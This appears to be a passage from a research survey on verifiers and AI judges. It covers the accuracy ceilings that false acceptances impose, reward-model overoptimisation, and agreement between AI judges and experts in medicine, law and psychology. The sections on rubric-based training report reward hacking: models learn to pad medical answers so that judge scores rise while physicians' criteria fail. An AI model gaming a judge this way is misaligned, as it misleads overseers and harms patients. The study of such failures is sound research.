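a/s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (f/τ)),

so for a given task it depends only on the ratio of false to true acceptances. On the hard task, a verifier that accepted every correct attempt would raise the ceiling only from 32% to 34%, while halving the false acceptances would raise it to 49%. To reach 90%, as on the easy task, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5%. The same verifier is therefore trustworthy on easy work and poor on hard work.

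Actual judges often have much higher false acceptance rates than the one in this example. On MATH-500, eight judges accepted an average of 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. At those rates, the ceilings for the two tasks would be about 65% and 9%. In medicine, *CLExEval* (2026) tested AI judges on answers that clinicians agreed were failures. The strictest judge, GPT-4o-mini, still approved nearly half of them. Even if it also accepted every good answer, its ceiling would be about 67% when half the attempts are good. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, but a specialised medical model approved more of these failed answers than any other judge tested.

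Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reached the same limit by a different route. They treat selection as moving probability away from the generator's usual answers and towards correct ones. Beyond a certain point, they find, freedom to move further from the generator no longer helps. For a system that submits the first accepted answer, the remaining shortfall from perfection is

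(1 − p) × (1 − p(τ − f)/s),

which is algebraically equal to 1 − a/s. If the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, τ − f is zero and the shortfall is 1 − p, the generator's own error rate. Such a verifier adds nothing, no matter how many attempts the system makes.

The limit matters much less when the verifier's false acceptance rate, f, is very low. Iyengar proves that N attempts lose at most N × f compared with using a verifier that accepts no wrong answers. If f is 0.1%, ten attempts lose at most one percentage point.

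### Mixed tasks and changing generators

The formula applies to one task at a time, but real sets of tasks mix easy and hard ones. On one set of 128 mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answered correctly in an average of 27% of its attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Thousands of attempts raised coverage to 98%, but a system that submitted the most common answer to each problem stayed near 43% correct.

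Adding a second generator helps less than one might expect, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar measured a gain of 1.6 points from mixing attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B, while a calculation that assumes independent failures predicts 5 points.

A verifier's error rates also depend on which generator it checks. Iyengar compared 17 models that wrote short programs. The verifier was the original set of tests from the HumanEval benchmark, and a larger set of tests determined which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across the 17 models, the better a model was at the tasks, the larger the share of its wrong programs that the original tests accepted.

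Reward models showed a similar effect, but it could be remedied by adjusting the pass mark. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the pass mark for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. This remedy isn't available for pass-or-fail tests, which have no adjustable pass mark. With either kind of verifier, developers need to measure it again whenever they replace the generator.

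### Do more judges help?

Developers often ask several judges and take the majority verdict. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true and false acceptance rates of a single judge call, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates for a majority of k calls. Because the ceiling depends on the ratio of the two rates, extra votes lower it when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁,

that is, when they inflate false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

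Taking a majority vote over many judge calls makes the more frequent verdict on an answer nearly certain to win, even when it is wrong. In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers are plausible enough to pass three judge calls in four, and the other 40% pass only one call in twenty. A single call accepts 47% of the wrong answers, but a very large panel accepts 60%, because all the plausible ones win a majority. Suppose also that 90% of the correct answers pass every call and the rest pass none, so a single call and the panel both accept 90% of them. If 40% of the attempts are correct, the ceiling on accuracy, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct, drops from 56% with a single call to 50% with the panel.

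Voting can also help when the same wrong answers get through. If every correct answer passes 60% of calls, a single judge rejects 40% of them, while a large panel accepts them all, which raises the ceiling from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar tested the condition on the eight judges' verdicts, comparing one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such calls. On MATH-500, using nine calls increased false acceptances by 5% and true acceptances by only 3%. It lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, although the average ceiling hardly moved. The extra calls cost money with almost no effect on measured success, which changed by no more than 0.3 points. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, and asking those judges again mostly repeats the mistake.

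On GPQA, the multiple-choice science test, nine calls cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised true acceptances by 7%. The ceiling rose on 86% of the questions. Measured success rose by 1.2 points with 4 attempts per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. A panel was therefore worth the extra calls on only one of the two benchmarks.

A panel can also require a unanimous vote instead of a majority. The unanimous panel in the Olympiad system of Moshkov and colleagues accepted 18.7% of correct proofs and 1.1% of incorrect ones. At those rates, the ceiling on a problem the generator solves 5% of the time would be 47%, compared with 32% in the table, but it would take about 50 attempts, on average, before anything passed.

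### What experts find among accepted answers

If precision falls as tasks get harder, an answer that passes only after many failures should be more suspect than one that passes on the first try. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction with human experts in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem and used a verifier that checked only whether the final answer matched the reference. They then grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. In the groups that needed more than two attempts, the verifier had rejected every solution before the accepted one.

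Three people with PhDs in mathematics re-examined 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group a solution came from. Two AI judges graded separate samples of 1,000 accepted solutions per group. The table gives the share of accepted solutions that each found to be wrong.

| Attempts needed | Mathematicians | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
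| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

In the hardest group, about half of the solutions that had passed were wrong, even though their final answers matched the reference. Both AI judges found the same upward trend but reported at most half as many errors as the mathematicians did. A developer who used one of these judges to estimate the verifier's precision would have greatly overestimated it.

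Mathematicians read only 100 solutions per group, which gives a margin of error of about nine or ten points. The increase from 28% to 35% could therefore be due to chance, though the increase from 28% to 49% is unlikely to be. Only one mathematician read each solution, so the experiment doesn't measure how often they would have disagreed. The two judge models are also much less capable than current models.

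False acceptances do more damage when a developer trains on the accepted solutions. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of solutions, one accepted and one rejected. Two attempts per problem produced 5,246 pairs, and the trained model averaged 21.7 on five mathematics benchmarks. Sixteen attempts per problem produced 16,241 pairs, but the average fell to 20.7. They attribute the drop to lucky guesses among the extra solutions. Their own method makes at most three attempts. If the first two fail, the model sees the correct answer and rewrites a failed solution to reach it. This method produced 6,197 pairs and an average of 22.2.

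### Training against an imperfect score

Under Iyengar's formula, extra attempts may stop helping but never reduce the chance of success. Training has no such guarantee because it changes the generator, and the new answers may differ from those used to measure the verifier's error rates.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in an artificial setting. Because collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

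Their measure of optimisation was d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection by highest score, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets the initial rate of improvement and β the rate at which the proxy's errors cancel it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs with up to 1,000 attempts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Going from 1,000 attempts to 60,000 in best-of-N raises d only from about 2.4 to 3.2, while reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model.

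Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall on its own. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores would favor high noise as well as high gold scores. With equal variation in the gold score and the noise, the gold score would still rise, on average by half as much as the proxy score. For it to fall, the proxy must be wrong in some other way, for example by being least reliable on the answers it scores highest.

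Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave higher peaks, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and fitted the peak gain in gold score with a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but √(log M) by only about 1.4.

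### Rubric scores that rise as answers get worse

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested at Scale AI whether a rubric's explicit criteria prevent over-optimisation. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b) to apply the rubrics. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

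With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the weak judge's new judgements at the start and 65% by the end. For the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score, 0.293, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training, when it scored 0.316.

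A better judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. It is much harder to list every way an answer could mislead than to list what a good one should include. In these rubrics, about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% depended on its being accurate or leaving something out.

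The way the criteria are added up can cause similar damage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a weighted sum of criteria, the kind of reward that gave the dangerous sodium bicarbonate answer 0.38. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The physicians' criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly. When given only the message "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

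The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The trained answers were four times as long as before, but shortening them by 42% did not raise the physicians' score. Replacing the judge with one from another model family did not change the ranking of the methods. Before any training, deleting the critical recommendation from answers lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

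They then grouped the same criteria, without changing their wording, so that a group earned credit only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method also specifies a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels a group's credit. This method raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8 and the detailed score to 35.0. The model still did worse on the physicians' criteria than it had before training. The problem also varied by field. In writing and general dialogue, judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model.

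### Did experts see the same thing?

AI judges did the final grading in both experiments. Physicians wrote the criteria that revealed the decline in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied them. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human graders on each criterion and found that it agreed with them about as well as human graders agree with one another. This agreement makes a spurious decline less likely, but it does not show how clinicians would have rated the answers as a whole. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) lists three medical studies that used AI judges in reinforcement learning, none of which demonstrated better clinical outcomes.

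The clearest test with human experts had a favourable result. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, a 2025 study at Meta, Goel, Hazra and colleagues trained a model to write research plans. Another model extracted research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria for a good plan for each goal. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans using these criteria, which were not shown to the model being trained. Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans from before and after training, and preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals. They also approved 84% of the extracted criteria.

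Two features of this design address faults that appeared in the medical experiments. Early runs had produced much longer plans, so Goel and colleagues penalised plans that exceeded a strict length limit. A plan also earned credit for a criterion only if the relevant part broke none of seven general guidelines, which included being specific, being well justified and having no overlooked flaws, so it could not earn points just by mentioning the right things. However, the experts judged only the written plans, and nobody ran the research to find out whether the preferred plans worked better.

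### Stopping before quality falls

Stopping early requires a signal other than the training score. In the runs with a weak judge, that score was highest at or near the end of training, after the panel's score had peaked. *Rubric Dropout* describes a direct check. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers to unfamiliar questions. Researchers track the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects.

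Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. When it stops shrinking, the model is no longer learning to follow the rubric. In all four main runs, this signal and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other.

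Stopping training at the right time would have saved the quarter of the HealthBench improvement that the weakly judged model later lost, but even at its best that model scored lower than the one trained with the stronger judge. A penalty for moving away from the original model has similar limits. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance from the original model. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, strengthening this penalty restored the physicians' score only once the model had stopped learning.

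### Combining verifiers

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, improved selection by giving more accurate verifiers more weight. Their system, Weaver, combines 33 reward models and AI judges. To find the weights without an answer key, it uses how often the verifiers agree. If their errors are independent, verifiers i and j both accept an answer with probability

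pτᵢτⱼ + (1 − p)fᵢfⱼ.

The left-out quantity is how often each pair actually accepts together, which is easy to count. Weaver estimates p from labels for about 1% of the data and searches for the values of τ and f that best fit all the pairs at once.

Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Its first answers were 68.4% accurate on average, and its most common answers were 72.2% accurate. Weaver, which weights and combines the scores of several verifiers, reached 87.7%, compared with 91.9% for a perfect verifier. An unweighted average of ten leading reward models reached only 69.1%, so the weighting mattered more than the number of verifiers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found that gains shrank as they added verifiers, because the later ones shared errors with those already in the group.

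The result does not carry over to every task. Iyengar submitted the answer with the highest Weaver score and got 86 to 93% right on MATH-500, compared with roughly 81% for the judges. On GPQA, the same method got about 43% right, less than a single judge call (46 to 49%). Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72.1% on GPQA Diamond. The two analyses used different versions of Llama and different sets of GPQA questions, which may explain part of the gap.

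Giving a verifier all the attempts together can also improve it. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small verifier that scores each solution using the others as context. On difficult mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of best-of-64 selection by up to 6% over strong alternatives. It also let the system stop early and reach the same accuracy in less than half the time.

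### Refreshing the judge

As training changes a generator, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from. Developers can collect new comparisons of the latest answers and retrain the reward model, much as DeepSeek kept labelling new proofs for its verifier. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated this cycle four times. It used a larger reward model in place of human raters, as Gao and colleagues did.

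Over-optimisation generally decreased with each round, and the gold score rose. Training on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than training on the latest batch alone. For most versions of the method, improvement slowed after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after four. Restarting the generator from its original state each round was the safest choice, because a generator carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The generator had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for large models.

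Developers can also repair the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes correcting the rubric's defects before training and taking further measures during training, such as leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each step.

### Choosing how much to verify

When a developer is selecting answers rather than training a model, Iyengar recommends measuring the verifier on a small sample of tasks with known answers, then using the formula to decide how many attempts to make and how often to check each one. Across the settings tested, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as using the strongest generator or the most judges, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

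Filtering single attempts lowered the success rate in the software repairs described earlier. For those repairs, the method selected no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. The method needs a sample that resembles the system's real work. When Iyengar sampled only the oldest of 175 software agents, every forecasting method badly underestimated how many problems the newer agents would solve.

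## How closely do AI judges agree with domain experts?

AI judges give nearly the same verdicts as domain experts on some tasks, but on others they agree with experts little more often than chance. Agreement is highest when the criteria are factual, such as whether a hospital summary matches the patient's record. It is lower when the criteria involve judging what is safe, sufficient or appropriate, though experts often disagree with each other on those questions too. Developers need these comparisons because they can only measure a verifier's error rates on work with known verdicts, and in most professional fields an expert has to supply those verdicts.

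### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is how often the judge and the expert give the same verdict, but it can make a judge look better than it is. If an expert approves 90 of 100 outputs and the judge approves all 100 regardless of their content, they agree 90% of the time, even though the judge has found none of the ten faulty outputs.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. Norman and colleagues define it as

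κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept to their usual rate of approval but gave verdicts independently of the other. For the judge that approves everything, pₑ is 1.0 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The table shows three judges that all agree with the expert 90% of the time.

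| Expert approves | Judge approves | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 0 |

*LAMUS* (2026), a study of US court opinions, lists the conventional labels for kappa: fair from 0.21, moderate from 0.41, substantial from 0.61 and almost perfect from 0.81. These labels are the same whatever the stakes, but a kappa of 0.6 might be good enough for sorting first drafts and far too low for checking drug doses.

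Kappa also becomes erratic when nearly all outputs get the same verdict, as *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) warns. Suppose the expert and the judge each reject two outputs in 100. If they reject different ones, they agree on 96% and kappa is −0.02. If they have one rejection in common, they agree on 98% and kappa is 0.49. A kappa from a set with very few faulty outputs therefore means little by itself.

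Kappa also doesn't separate harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. In the earlier example, two judges each made 26 mistakes in 100 verdicts. The judge that accepted half of the wrong outputs has a kappa of 0.42, and the judge that accepted none has 0.51, so both count as moderate agreement.

When judges and experts give numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation, which measures whether the scores rise and fall together. A judge that always scored two points above the expert would correlate perfectly with the expert without ever giving the same score. A developer could use that judge to rank outputs, but applying the expert's pass mark to its scores could pass outputs the expert would fail.

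### Correct answers and human preferences

In June 2026, Norman and colleagues published what they describe as the largest systematic evaluation of AI judges, covering 21 judges, three benchmarks and about 541,000 judgements. MT-Bench, from the chatbot study by Zheng and colleagues, records which of two answers a person preferred. In JudgeBench, one answer in each pair is objectively correct. RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. The table compares a judge released in May 2024 with one released in February 2026.

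| Benchmark | GPT-4o: agreement | GPT-4o: kappa | Claude Opus 4.6: agreement | Claude Opus 4.6: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 67% | 0.31 | 96% | 0.88 |
| RewardBench | 88% | 0.75 | 94% | 0.88 |
| MT-Bench | 83% | 0.45 | 85% | 0.49 |

The newer model is much better at recognising a correct answer but hardly better at predicting a person's preference. The other judges follow the same pattern, with kappas ranging from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench but only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench. People differ in what they prefer, which limits how closely any judge can match their choices. A judge's rank on one benchmark was also a poor guide to its rank on another. For example, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

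Norman and colleagues emphasise that kappa is 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement on MT-Bench. They say that a judge with 85% agreement there has a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the difference to chance agreement. Chance agreement cannot explain all of it, because 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 with two equally common labels and 0.78 with the chance rate of one third that they cite.

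Ties probably explain the gap between the agreement figure and kappa. MT-Bench lets people call two answers equally good. The agreement figure leaves out those comparisons, while kappa apparently includes them. Suppose people call 20 of 100 comparisons a tie and the judge never does. If the judge agrees with them on 85% of the other 80, it agrees on 68 of all 100. Chance agreement is 40%, so kappa is 0.47, very close to the reported value. Under these assumptions, even a judge that matched every clear preference would reach a kappa of only 0.67.

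Much of the gap on MT-Bench therefore probably comes from judges picking a winner where people saw a tie. JudgeBench has no such ties. GPT-4o's 67% agreement on JudgeBench would give a kappa of 0.33 if its two labels were equally common. That is close to the reported 0.31, so the large improvement on objectively correct answers does not depend on how ties are counted.

The same data show that a judge can be consistent and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when the test was repeated (reliability 0.99), but it favoured the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Norman and colleagues recommend that developers report kappa, swap the order of the answers, repeat each test at least three times and use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. The researchers switched off or limited the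 built-in reasoning of several newer models, so those models might do better in normal use.

### Dietitians and psychologists

The three benchmarks contain mostly general questions. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) is an early and careful comparison of an AI judge with domain experts. The participants were ten registered dietitians, with an average of 9.6 years of experience, and ten clinical psychologists, with an average of 15.2. Each group received 25 questions from its own field, on subjects such as food allergies and managing disease for the dietitians, and anxiety and autism for the psychologists. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo each answered every question. The experts and GPT-4, acting as the judge, then chose the better answer and explained why.

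| Who agreed with whom on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with lay people | 76% | 76% |

With only two answers to choose from, guessing would produce about 50% agreement. Kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance. If the experts and the judge each chose each answer about half the time, kappa between the judge and the experts would be 0.28 in dietetics and 0.20 in mental health, compared with 0.50 and 0.44 among the experts. By this measure, the judge agreed with the experts only about half as much as they agreed with one another.

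Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised agreement by four points in each field, or one question in 25. Its effects on narrower questions were erratic. In mental health, agreement about which answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40%, while in dietetics, agreement about accuracy rose from 56% to 67%. Each of these percentages is based on about ten questions, too few for firm conclusions.

The lay people were ten crowdworkers per field who answered the same question about which response was better overall. GPT-4 agreed with them much more often than with the experts. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers had mostly trained such models on lay people's preferences, but they did not test this explanation. A developer who had checked this judge only against lay people would have seen 80% agreement and might have trusted it with clinical advice.

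The written explanations show some of what the judge overlooked. One dietitian objected that an answer failed to warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told the person what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such harmful or inaccurate advice and instead praised answers for following the instructions. It also tended to treat longer, more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts worried that too much detail would confuse or alarm a client. Both the judge and the experts favoured answers that sent people to a professional.

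GPT-4 is now very old, and there seems to be no published repeat of this experiment with a current model. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports the nearest newer test, on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

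Those kappas are far above the values implied by the 2024 percentages, but the task was also easier to agree on because the raters applied specific safety criteria instead of choosing the better answer overall. The jury's agreement varied widely between criteria. It was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to refer the user to help, but only 0.34 on a criterion called "Embellishes". A developer who saw only the overall figure would miss that weakness.

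### Medicine

Medicine has the most evidence, and two reviews from 2026 summarize it. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* covers 49 studies. It reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation tasks, 0.64 to 0.79 on benchmark tasks, and 0.47 to 0.90 on diagnostic reasoning. These figures combine different statistics, including correlations and F1 scores, so they are better evidence of which tasks are harder than of how much harder they are. The testing was also often limited, with no human evaluators in 13 of the studies and a median of three in the other 36.

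Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 studies. Thirteen reported a rate of agreement with experts (median 0.83), ten reported kappa (median 0.78), and thirteen reported correlations (median 0.69). These medians describe a small minority of the judges in use, and researchers may be more willing to publish agreement figures when they are good.

Individual studies follow the same order of difficulty. Agreement was 89% in a study of 13,290 separate statements in hospital summaries, and 73% for mental-health counselling, where the criteria are more subjective. The results on safety are mixed. Three judges working together with a detailed rubric reached 90% agreement on the adequacy and safety of lung-cancer advice. But GPT-4o's scores for counselling replies on five subjective aspects of safety correlated at only 0.48 with the experts'.

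Li and colleagues also give examples of how much an agreement figure can depend on the measure used. In one study, 80% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of only 0.59, because one rating was much more common than the others. In another, a judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is easy when the experts disagree, because any of several conflicting ratings will count as a match.

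Agreement also depends on the test cases, even with a recent judge. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it validated medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts. Agreement on ordinary material may therefore be a poor predictor of how a judge will handle the unusual errors it is supposed to catch.

### Law

The legal studies reached different conclusions. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) used ten cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each case, two computer programs and a legal expert each picked out the passages that supported the finding of a violation, producing 30 sets. A second expert then decided whether each set supported the finding and whether it was enough to establish it. Three AI judges answered the same two questions.

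Kappa between the judges and the second expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40. The best result, from Llama 3.1 70B on whether the passages were enough, had a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.71, so its true agreement could be anywhere from negligible to substantial. Its kappa fell to 0.30 when it was shown examples of the expert's decisions. Namazov and colleagues conclude that open models are not yet reliable enough to act as legal judges, but their evidence is too limited for such a general conclusion. The three models date from 2023 and 2024, and only one expert graded each set, so it is unknown how well a second lawyer would have agreed.

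*Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result on Chinese criminal cases. A model listed the factors relevant to the sentence in each of 200 cases, such as the sum stolen or whether the defendant had confessed. Three legal experts and three AI judges rated every list from 1 to 10. Qwen3-32B's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' combined ratings, compared with 0.64 among the experts. The correlation was 0.45 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.32 for GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's was lower because it had seen less Chinese legal text in training. If so, a judge that agrees well with experts on one country's law may agree poorly on another's.

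The two tasks differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. The judges in the Chinese study worked from written criteria and could check each factor against the facts of the case. In the European study, the expert saw only the selected passages, many of them broken fragments, and had to decide whether they justified a legal conclusion. The studies also used different measures, and a judge's ratings can correlate well with experts' ratings while being consistently higher or lower.

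*AppellateGen* (2026) found an intermediate level of agreement. Four legal experts reviewed 50 appeal cases, and the AI judge's kappa with them was 0.45 on one categorical prediction. This is moderate agreement on the conventional scale, though the paper calls it substantial. On four scored qualities, the correlation between the AI judge's scores and the experts' ranged from 0.45 for consistency with the facts to 0.77 for consistency of the verdict. The low correlation on facts is surprising because AI judges usually do best there.

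### Professional work

OpenAI tested an automatic grader on the professional tasks in GDPval. The grader compared pairs of finished work, as the human experts had done, and agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues released the grader as an experimental and cheaper option, but they don't consider it a full substitute for comparison by human experts, which they still recommend. They also didn't use it on some tasks because of its limitations. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer agreement figure.

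*MKA* (2026), a later benchmark of professional tasks, applies GDPval's measure of agreement to a different kind of question. Its judge, which can use tools, decides whether work meets specific criteria, such as whether a computed value falls within a set tolerance. The judge agreed with human raters on 96.2% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.91, while the raters agreed with one another on 99.8%. The 3.6-point gap is slightly smaller than on GDPval, but when experts are nearly unanimous, most of the judge's disagreements with them are likely to be its own mistakes.

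Agreement can also look higher when experts review a judge's grades than when they grade the work themselves. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders first wrote their own rubrics and scored answers to business cases. The AI judge's score was within ten percentage points of a human's 40% of the time, and two human scores were that close 46.7% of the time. When the graders then reviewed the automatic grading, they called 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable. Experts can find a grade defensible even if they would probably not have given it themselves, so their approval is weaker evidence of agreement than independent scores.

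### When experts disagree with each other

The business graders illustrate the best argument for AI judges, which is that when two qualified people often score the same work differently, it is unfair to expect a judge to match either of them closely. A fairer test is whether the judge agrees with an expert as well as another expert would. Some judges pass this test on complex medical questions. In MedHELM, a medical benchmark, score agreement between a panel of AI judges and clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 among clinicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect. HealthBench gave a similar result for physicians.

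*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports the same for scientific work. Five experts and the AI judges assessed whether submissions were valid, whether they relied on memorised laws and how well their structure matched. On each question, the judges agreed with the experts' combined verdicts (kappa 0.77 to 0.84) at a level within the range for pairs of experts. This comparison slightly favours the judges, because combining five verdicts evens out individual experts' mistakes. But the judges also agreed with each expert separately, with kappas of 0.66 to 0.88.

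A simple calculation shows when this test is a good one. Suppose every output has one right verdict, an expert gives it with probability a and the judge with probability j, and all their mistakes are independent. Then

- two experts agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and
- the judge and an expert agree with probability aj + (1 − a)(1 − j).

As long as the experts do better than chance, a judge is as accurate as they are if and only if it agrees with them as often as they agree with each other (j = a). When it agrees with them less often, the same formulas estimate how much less accurate it is.

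| Judge | Experts with each other | Judge with experts | Implied accuracy of an expert | Implied accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, dietetics | 75% | 64% | 85% | 70% |
| GPT-4, mental health | 72% | 60% | 83% | 65% |
| GDPval grader | 71% | 66% | 82% | 75% |

These figures are only illustrative, because GDPval allows ties and many preferences have no right answer. Still, they show that a grader can trail experts by more in accuracy than in agreement. The GDPval grader trails them by five points in agreement and about eight in implied accuracy.

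The calculation fails if the experts make the same mistakes, perhaps because they had the same training. Their agreement then overstates their accuracy, and a judge would score lower for avoiding a mistake they share. The calculation also fails if the experts rarely agree, because almost any judge could then agree with them as often as they agree with each other.

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the correlation between human raters of emotional support conversations at about 0.45. Their AI judge's correlation with people's ratings was about 0.40, but those were supporters' ratings of themselves, many of them tied near the top of a five-point scale. A statistic that handles ties better put the agreement at only 0.15. They therefore argue for testing such judges in other ways, such as checking whether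 judges from different model families rank the same systems alike.

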